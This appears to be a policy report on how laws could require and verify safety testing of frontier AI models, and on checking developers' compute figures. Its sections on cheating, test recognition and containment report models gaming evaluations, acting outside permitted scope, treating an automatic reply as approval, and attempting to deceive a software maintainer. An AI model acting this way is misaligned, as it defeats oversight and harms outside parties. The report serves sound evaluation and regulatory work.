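A drafter can limit the testing duty to catastrophic risks or follow the Code and include manipulation. The narrower list is easier to test, because a working exploit is easier to recognise than a gradual shift in public opinion. But a narrow definition can leave out more than its drafters intended. The state laws do not cover cyberattacks that a hacker directs, so a developer could decide not to test how much its model helps hackers. The FRONTIER Act lists a "cyber weapon" alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it would cover such help if the help is not publicly available.

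The duty should also specify what to measure. Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do without such pressure, for example whether it deceives its operators. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get dangerous help despite the developer's protections. A law that requires only an "assessment of catastrophic risk" lets the developer choose whichever kind of test makes the model look safest.

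Not every model needs all three kinds of test. If a model cannot write a working exploit, there is little point in testing whether it refuses to. A law could require capability tests for all covered models and safeguard tests only for those that score above a set level. Behaviour tests should apply to all covered models from the start, though, because a model that deliberately underperforms would invalidate its capability results. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI asked Congress to require alignment tests, which are a kind of behaviour test.

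### Timing the tests

Most of the enacted duties centre on release, but some dangers arise earlier. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A duty to test before release would have come too late to prevent it.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they review test results before deciding whether to use a model internally. They would also have to send the regulator a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. A developer could therefore use a new model internally for most of that period before the regulator heard about it.

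Amodei would require a risk assessment before training or internal use. He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A waiting period reduces risk only if the law also requires testing during that time and allows a longer wait if the results are bad.

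In September 2026, OpenAI called for a rule that would apply even earlier, requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not break out of its training environment before the next review. The developer could support it with evidence that the latest saved version lacks the necessary hacking skills, that those skills are unlikely to appear in the next stage, and that monitoring would catch an attempt. A reviewer would look for the weakest step, which here is probably the prediction about the next stage, because abilities can appear abruptly. Frequent reviews make that prediction easier.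 If a law required a new safety case each time training compute doubled, a run that had its first review at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and ended at 2 × 10^26 would need three more.

A safety case makes the developer address dangers that no standard test covers, and it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to continue. But it can be persuasive and still be wrong. The developer chooses the evidence and knows the system far better than the reviewer, so requiring a safety case achieves little unless someone competent can reject it.

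The Code of Practice requires developers to fully assess a model before release and to run lighter evaluations during development. Developers set the points for these lighter evaluations in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute or when more staff get access to the model.

A law needs to specify when a developer must retest a model after release. The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report after a "substantial modification", but the term covers only changes in how a developer deploys the model. Suppose a developer gives a released model another month of reinforcement learning that doubles its success rate at hacking, then offers it through the same service at the same price. The developer could argue that it owes no new report because the model isn't new and its deployment hasn't changed. Adding "or in what the model can do" to the definition would cover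 this case.

### Who runs the tests

Only developers can test a model throughout training without special arrangements, but they lose money if it fails a test. A government laboratory has no financial stake in the result and can use classified knowledge of weapons, though it may lack staff. Private evaluators can add capacity, but they depend on developers for access and often for payment.

California's legislature added a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote (CSIS). The law now requires a large developer only to disclose the extent to which it used one. Amodei's proposal would have government agencies or licensed third parties run mandatory tests. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, in a bill also called the SAFE AI Act (Crowell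 & Moring).

A law can split the tests between the developer and an outside body. The developer could run frequent tests during training, and the outside body could repeat the few that determine whether the developer may proceed with the model.

### One duty at five strengths

The hacking test from the discussion of capability thresholds shows how much the wording of a testing duty matters. The model breaks into two or three of 50 programs when it gets one attempt at each, and about 32 when it gets 20 attempts at each. For each level of strictness, the table gives a possible clause and a way the model's developer could comply with it while leaving the danger largely in place.

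| Strength | Clause on cyberattack risk | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results | "The developer shall publish the results of any cyberattack tests before release." | Allow one attempt per program, report two or three successes and release the model |
| Follow own framework | "The developer shall publish and follow a framework for testing cyberattack ability and applying safeguards." | Require safeguards only from 40 successes, score 32 and release without them |
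| Meet minimum requirements | "The framework shall provide for 20 attempts at each of 50 programs, and for safeguards from 10 successes." | Score 32 and add safeguards that stop only careless attackers |
| Reach a level of safety | "The developer shall not release the model unless its anticipated benefits outweigh its cyberattack risk." | Assume large benefits and a low probability of attack |
| Obtain clearance | "The developer shall not release the model until the agency has tested it and approved its safeguards." | Use the model internally without safeguards while it waits |

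The first two clauses help the public judge a developer that reports honestly, but they do little to protect anyone from one that wants to avoid the issue. The clause on minimum requirements is the first whose result the developer cannot choose, but it sets no standard for how well the required safeguards must work.

A measurable standard would fix that more reliably than weighing benefits. The clause could allow release only if skilled outside testers, working for 200 hours with the safeguards on, obtained working attacks on at most one of the 50 programs. The developer could still comply with a model whose safeguards would fail against better attackers or a longer effort, but it could not comply by changing an estimate. Applying the same clause to internal use, with limits on staff access in place of public safeguards, would deal with the gap in the last row.

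The strength of a clearance requirement depends on its details. Under a rule like S. 2938, as LegisLetter describes it, the developer could join the programme, score 32 and release the model with no safeguards. If approval became automatic after a deadline, the developer could get it by waiting.

### Flexible standards or fixed rules

Lawmakers deciding how strong to make a testing duty are partly choosing between flexible standards, which state a goal and let the developer choose the method, and fixed rules, which prescribe the method or the result.

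The best argument for flexibility is that tests become outdated quickly. The public hacking benchmark ExploitBench is already too easy for GPT-6 Astra. If a statute required that benchmark, developers would have to keep running it and might treat a good result as enough. They could also train their models for a fixed test. Under a flexible duty, a developer can replace an outdated test as soon as it notices the problem, which is usually before a regulator does. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, also warns that overly restrictive rules "not calibrated for risk" could face challenges in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

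The argument for fixed rules is that a company that sets its own test can choose one it will pass. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that without common standards, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them and courts have trouble deciding who is liable. It proposes that the government define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. It bases these levels on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

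The nuclear comparison supports matching safeguards to danger better than it supports a fixed scale for AI. Engineers can weigh radioactive material and calculate how much could escape, but AI testers have no equivalent measure. However, if OpenAI can decide without one that a model has reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a regulator can at least write a common definition of that level and revise it as tests improve.

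A statute can fix the list of risks, when developers must test, the duty to stop after a bad result, and who decides that a result is bad, because none of these depends on the latest benchmark. The argument for flexibility is much stronger for the content of the tests, which changes every few months. The regulator can set test methods and pass marks by regulation and revise them at least once a year, the interval in section 3 of the FRONTIER Act. Developers could still use a better test than the required one if they ran both until the regulator approved the replacement.

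## What makes a safety test result reliable

A regulation that sets a pass mark must also specify the test conditions. The same model can pass or fail depending on the software around it, the number of attempts it gets and what the testers count as a success. Some of the clearest measurements of these effects come from general benchmarks for puzzles and programming, but tests for dangerous abilities use similar methods and have the same weaknesses.

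### Software and running time

During a test, a program called a harness passes the model its inputs, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much it can remember from earlier steps. The ARC Prize Foundation compared two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. With the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six settings for how much it reasons:

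| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All twelve scores are accurate, but if a law had set its threshold at 50%, OpenAI could have put Astra above or below it by choosing the settings.

News coverage often left out the test settings. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch story compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The like-for-like gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol's score had already tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

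ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. One uses a standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test, to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other measures what a model can do with software built for it. A test for dangerous abilities should use the best software available, because an attacker will. But if the rule only requires the highest possible score, a developer can never be sure it has tried hard enough. A standard could set a minimum harness and budget, and require the developer to report any higher score it gets by other means.

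The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising a test's cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Limits on running time have a similar effect. In AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, which simulates the well-defended network of a small research company, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. It would also have exaggerated the difference between that model and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed a median of only 15.4 hours.

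### Chance and the number of attempts

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The highest rate that testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A model that fails every attempt in a small test might still have a success rate of one in four. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 failures without a single success, because a model with a 1% success rate has just under a 5% chance of failing 299 times in a row. Even a 1% rate can matter when an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

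| Successes | True rates compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 6% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% to 1% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% to 100% |

The rows with no successes or no failures have a one-sided limit, and the other two have a range with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The last row is GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy, which Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even a perfect record over 12 runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about one in five.

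Chance matters most near a pass mark. In the earlier hacking example, safeguards become compulsory when a model breaks into at least 10 of 50 programs. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% per program will score below 10 in 44% of tests and escape the duty. The law could instead require the developer to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 20%. To pass, the model could break into no more than five of the 50 programs. Some safer models would fail this stricter test, since one with a true rate of 10% would still score above five in 38% of tests. But the developer could reduce this risk by testing the model on more programs. A simple pass mark gives developers a reason to keep the test small, because a model that should fail is more likely to pass a small test by chance.

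These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the test programs resemble the ones an attacker would choose. Twenty attempts at one program provide less information than one attempt at each of 20 programs, because that one program may be too hard for the model. *NIST AI 800-3*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, as Executive Gov explains. A regulator usually cares about the general accuracy, which is less certain.

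The test plan should state the number of attempts, because a developer that stops as soon as the score looks good will bias the score. AISI has released a tool that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough, which saves money without favouring either result.

### Cheating and scoring rules

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

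- When cheating attempts counted as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- When METR discarded those attempts, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- When they counted as successes, it was over 270 hours, far beyond what the test can measure reliably.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own numbers.

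METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits a test of programming ability, since a model that copies the answer has not done the work. In a hacking test, the same rule could hide a dangerous ability, because breaking into the scoring software is a kind of hacking. A standard should require testers to choose the rule before the test and, if cheating is common, to report the score under each possible rule.

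Models cheat on tests often enough to need a rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model studied attempted to cheat in some hacking tests. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. Successful cheating appears to be rarer. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's AI testing centre, searched the centre's old transcripts and found that models had solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on one public hacking benchmark and 4.8% on an internal one. On the internal benchmark, models had crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

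Asking the model is a poor way to check for cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. Developers should do the same and report how many transcripts people read.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A benchmark can give wrong results even if the testers run it perfectly. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems and runs automatic tests on each fix. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Some tests rejected correct fixes for using a different function name from the original, and others checked for features that were not in the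 instructions.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But models could also pass some of them by recalling the problem or its solution. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions, which it must have seen in training. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

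OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score, 80.3%, must come from broken tasks.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people judge these benchmarks, but Epoch AI, an outside group, agrees with it about the first one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates that benchmark as "Flawed". In a safety test, rejecting correct solutions makes a dangerous model look safe, while leaked answers make a harmless model look dangerous. These errors may not cancel out, so a standard should require someone other than the task's author to check that each task is solvable and to audit the tasks that every model fails.

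Keeping test questions secret helps guard against leaks. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. These tests still need independent review, as does the classified US benchmark.

### Safeguards on or off

Commercial models come with filters that block dangerous requests. Testers often turn these off to find out what the model itself can do. NIST's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

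AISI turned off the cyber filters when it tested whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the permitted scope of a simulated exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits these percentages is 48. With no attacks in 48 runs, GPT-5.5 could still have a true rate of up to 6%, so its difference from Sol could be chance. The difference between Astra and Sol is much harder to explain by chance.

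These results do not measure how often the product on sale would do the same, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The instructions also affected the result. Astra often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

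A test report should give results both with and without safeguards. The result without them shows how much depends on the filters, and how dangerous the model would be if someone stole the weights. The result with them is a better guide to what customers can do, provided the testers try hard to get past the filters.

### From test scores to real harm

A high score in a simulation does not establish that a model can cause the same harm outside it. The Zero Energy simulation had automated protection but no human defenders, and some standard Windows protections were off. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack. But AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would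 help a human attacker.

A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI models help people with a task. In a trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the ordinary internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial found no benefit but could not rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

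The participants also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. A law could hardly require a trial of this size before every release, but governments could run one occasionally to check whether the cheaper tests predicted its result. If models do well on written biology questions but do not help novices in the laboratory, the written test alone is a poor basis for imposing costly duties.

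### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research reported how often a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, which rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases during one experimental training run. Realistic test environments do not always prevent detection. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test environment, even though staff had tried to hide the institute's identity.

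A model that knows it is being tested can appear safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It might also take risks in a simulation that it would avoid if real people could suffer. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, but thought the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

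METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behavior. If future models show much less misbehavior, METR might become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

A standard cannot require that a model never recognise a test, but it can require developers to look for the effect:

- Report how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, and whether it behaves differently in those cases.
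- Repeat part of the test with fewer signs that it is artificial, and compare the results.
- Build some scenarios from real incidents or ordinary use. AISI found past incidents valuable for this, though they cannot reveal entirely new kinds of failure.
- Compare the test results with the model's behaviour after release.

The count of mentions is only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

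### Containing the model under test

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the rate for isolated runs could be quite different.

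In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules.

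Developers have had similar failures, as in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's models also gained access to three organisations' systems after a configuration error left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security. A second independent tester disclosed its own cases on 4 August 2026, the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

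A law that requires dangerous tests should also require testers to contain them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the test. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, testers should allow only listed network connections, be able to stop an agent quickly and expect it to find any mistake in the setup. The company's leadership should approve a risk assessment before the test begins.

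Containment makes some tests less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, but real attackers can look things up and download tools. Testers can reduce this difference by copying useful tools and documents into the test environment beforehand. Otherwise, if a model fails the task offline, they should treat that as weak evidence that it is safe.

### Official standards

No official body has published a complete standard for testing frontier models that a statute could simply adopt. The nearest documents cover parts of the job:

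| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Automated benchmarks for language models |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Statistics for benchmark results |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary, October 2026 | Incidents in training and testing |
| International network's best practices | Published July 2026 | Running automated tests |
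| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation manages AI |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". NIST (2026) opened another draft, AI 200-2, for comment in August and invited responses from both the people who write test reports and those who use them, such as procurement officers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the first document and helped write the second. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

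The international document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government testing bodies, leaves out the tests that matter most for frontier AI laws. It excludes attempts to get past a model's safeguards and tests of agents that use tools over many steps. It also excludes the interpretation of results. A regulator could use it to run a virology quiz but not the hacking test on 50 programs.

AISI publishes methods and software, including a protocol for elicitation experiments. In October 2026 it also described the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. Developers are not required to adopt any of these.

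The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's management processes, so a company can meet it without reaching any particular test result. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the AI Act's high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is used until a harmonised European standard appears, so the standardised protocols that Article 55 requires are still largely missing.

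### A checklist for test reports

A regulator can decide what a test report must contain before anyone agrees on the best tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The same rule suits test reports, because a new harness or another month of training can make a result obsolete.

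The checklist below could apply to any test of a dangerous ability. Its last column lists grounds for rejecting the report or asking for more work.

| Item | What the report should state | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and which safeguards were on | The developer plans to release a different version |
| Plan | Pass mark, scoring rule and stopping rule, dated before the first run | The developer changed a rule after it had results |
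| Effort | Harness, tools, time and computing budget, with the highest score from any setup | Scores were still rising when the budget ran out |
| Result | Successes and attempts for each task, with a 95% interval | The interval includes rates on both sides of the legal line |
| Cheating | Attempts found, transcripts read by people, and the score under each scoring rule | The choice of rule changes the conclusion |
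| Test quality | Who checked that the tasks were solvable, and whether answers could have leaked | Nobody independent examined the tasks that every model failed |
| Recognition | How often the model mentioned a test, and its results with fewer clues | It behaved better when it mentioned a test |
| Containment | Network access, live monitoring and any action outside the limits | The model reached an outside system and the cause is unknown |
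| Real-world limits | Differences between the test and real use, and which way each affects the score | The report claims safety from a simulation alone |
| Expiry | Changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards that would end the report's validity | One of those changes has already happened |

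## Checking a developer's compute figure from outside

If a developer reports no compute figure, or a suspiciously low one, a regulator can estimate the training compute from the chips the developer used. The estimate is often too rough to decide a close case, but it can justify demanding the developer's own logs, which are more precise. Regulators have little experience of such checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed the EU's rules, the former US executive order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of confirming them.

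### The hardware estimate

The outside estimate multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs.

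Suppose a regulator learns that a developer ran 30,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers.

At 30%: 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

At 50%: 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Both results are well above the EU threshold, but only the higher one exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The run exceeds the American threshold if utilisation averages more than about 43%.

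The developer's log of how many tokens the model processed each second would show whether this run crossed the threshold. Multiplying that rate by the operations needed per token gives the speed the chips achieved. A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the run crossed the threshold if it averaged more than about 5.4 million tokens a second.

The regulator also needs to know the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the estimate at 30% utilisation to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

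The estimate also depends on the stage of training, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1–10% in an appendix. If the example run spent its first 60 days on pre-training at 45% utilisation and its last 30 on reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 1.05 × 10^26 at 45% throughout.

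### Records from the developer and its suppliers

The table lists the available evidence, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive to set up.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove | Trade secrets revealed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed calculation | Developer | What the developer claims, and who is responsible for the claim | Model size, amount of data | The inputs are false |
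| Training logs | Developer | Operations performed at each stage | Training methods, and possibly weights and data | The developer forges or withholds logs |
| Cloud bills, chip purchases | Developer and its suppliers | The most the developer could have used | Spending and hardware | They do not link chips to a model |
| Electricity use | Utility or data-centre operator | Many chips were running, and when | Size and timing of the work | Other heavy computing looks similar |
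| Outside estimates | Research groups | A plausible range | None beyond what is already public | The error is threefold or more |
| Cloud-provider reports | Cloud company | Chip-hours used by each customer | Scale and schedule of the work | The developer owns its chips or uses several providers |
| Counters built into chips | Chip owner | Operations performed | Very little, in the best designs | Secure versions do not exist yet |

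A signed calculation proves little by itself, but the regulator can test it. If the developer in the example reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that figure would imply that its chips ran at less than 9% of their peak speed. That is far below the usual range, so the regulator would have good reason to ask for the logs.

A developer can forge its logs, but an examiner can test them by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. The examiner picks a stretch at random, repeats it from the saved copy at its start and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Ansari finds that this method still needs research, since no version is both provably secure and practical for a frontier model. The method also exposes the weights and data, so one proposal would run the check on computers that both sides trust.

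Bills are most useful for ruling a developer out. A company that spent $20 million on all its computing almost certainly did not train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $70 million even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices. A large bill proves much less, because most of the money goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for other work, including experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, some of which counts towards the EU threshold.

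A developer with its own data centre can mislead more easily. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its chips for training and 80% to serve customers, when the whole site is actually working on one training run. If the 30,000 chips in the earlier example were the declared 20% of such a site, the training run would use five times the declared compute, or 3.5 × 10^26 to 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

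A regulator could respond by requiring the owner to account for all its computing. The owner declares every use, the regulator verifies the declarations, and together they compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible within a year. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests capping the ratio of hardware operations to declared operations, which would limit how much undeclared work a developer could pass off as repetition.

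An audit that accounted for 95% of the computing at one of the largest AI companies could still miss a frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 30% utilisation, that much computing power could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days, and 5% of it could do so in about six weeks.

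Electricity records can reveal that a large cluster exists. By Epoch AI's method, the 30,000 chips would draw about 41 megawatts at their peak:

30,000 × 700 watts × 1.82 for other server parts × 1.08 for cooling and other losses ≈ 41 megawatts

But climate simulations and other scientific computing can have a power profile similar to that of AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify them. The regulator also has to know the type of chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 performs about 1.8 times as many operations per watt as the H100, which would raise the lower estimate in the example from 7 × 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector could identify and count the chips by visiting the site, which Ansari considers feasible now, though it takes a lot of staff time.

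### Estimates by outside researchers

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database of models by how far it could be from the truth. The labels correspond to 90% intervals, which determine how far above or below the US threshold an estimate must be before it is persuasive:

| Label | Possible error | Whole range above 10^26 FLOP if the estimate exceeds | Whole range below 10^26 FLOP if the estimate is under |
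|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI classes its estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the figure at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure could be too high or too low by a factor of 31, the true value could be anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both the EU and US thresholds.

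Estimates for closed models released in 2026 are scarce because developers have stopped publishing the necessary information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Researchers cannot count the training operations without the parameter count and data size, and they have to guess the training time when they estimate compute from hardware. Developers also rarely publish utilisation, another input to the hardware estimate. In one analysis of growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

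Apart from rough inferences from benchmark scores, the remaining outside estimates are often guesswork. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips working with 8-bit numbers for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. Halving all three of the power, time and utilisation would still leave 1.6 × 10^26, so Mythos probably exceeds the US threshold if the assumptions are roughly right. A regulator may have enough reason to open an inquiry based on this estimate, but could hardly use it to fine a company.

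### Reports from cloud companies

To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one rents and for how long. Executive Order 14110 tried to use such records by directing that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The order was revoked, so it remains unclear how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to mislead the provider.

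*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar system for enforcing export controls. The cloud company would apply the hardware formula to each customer's jobs, add up the results and check them against the hours it billed. Twice a year, it would report the totals to the Commerce Department's export-control office or to accredited auditors.

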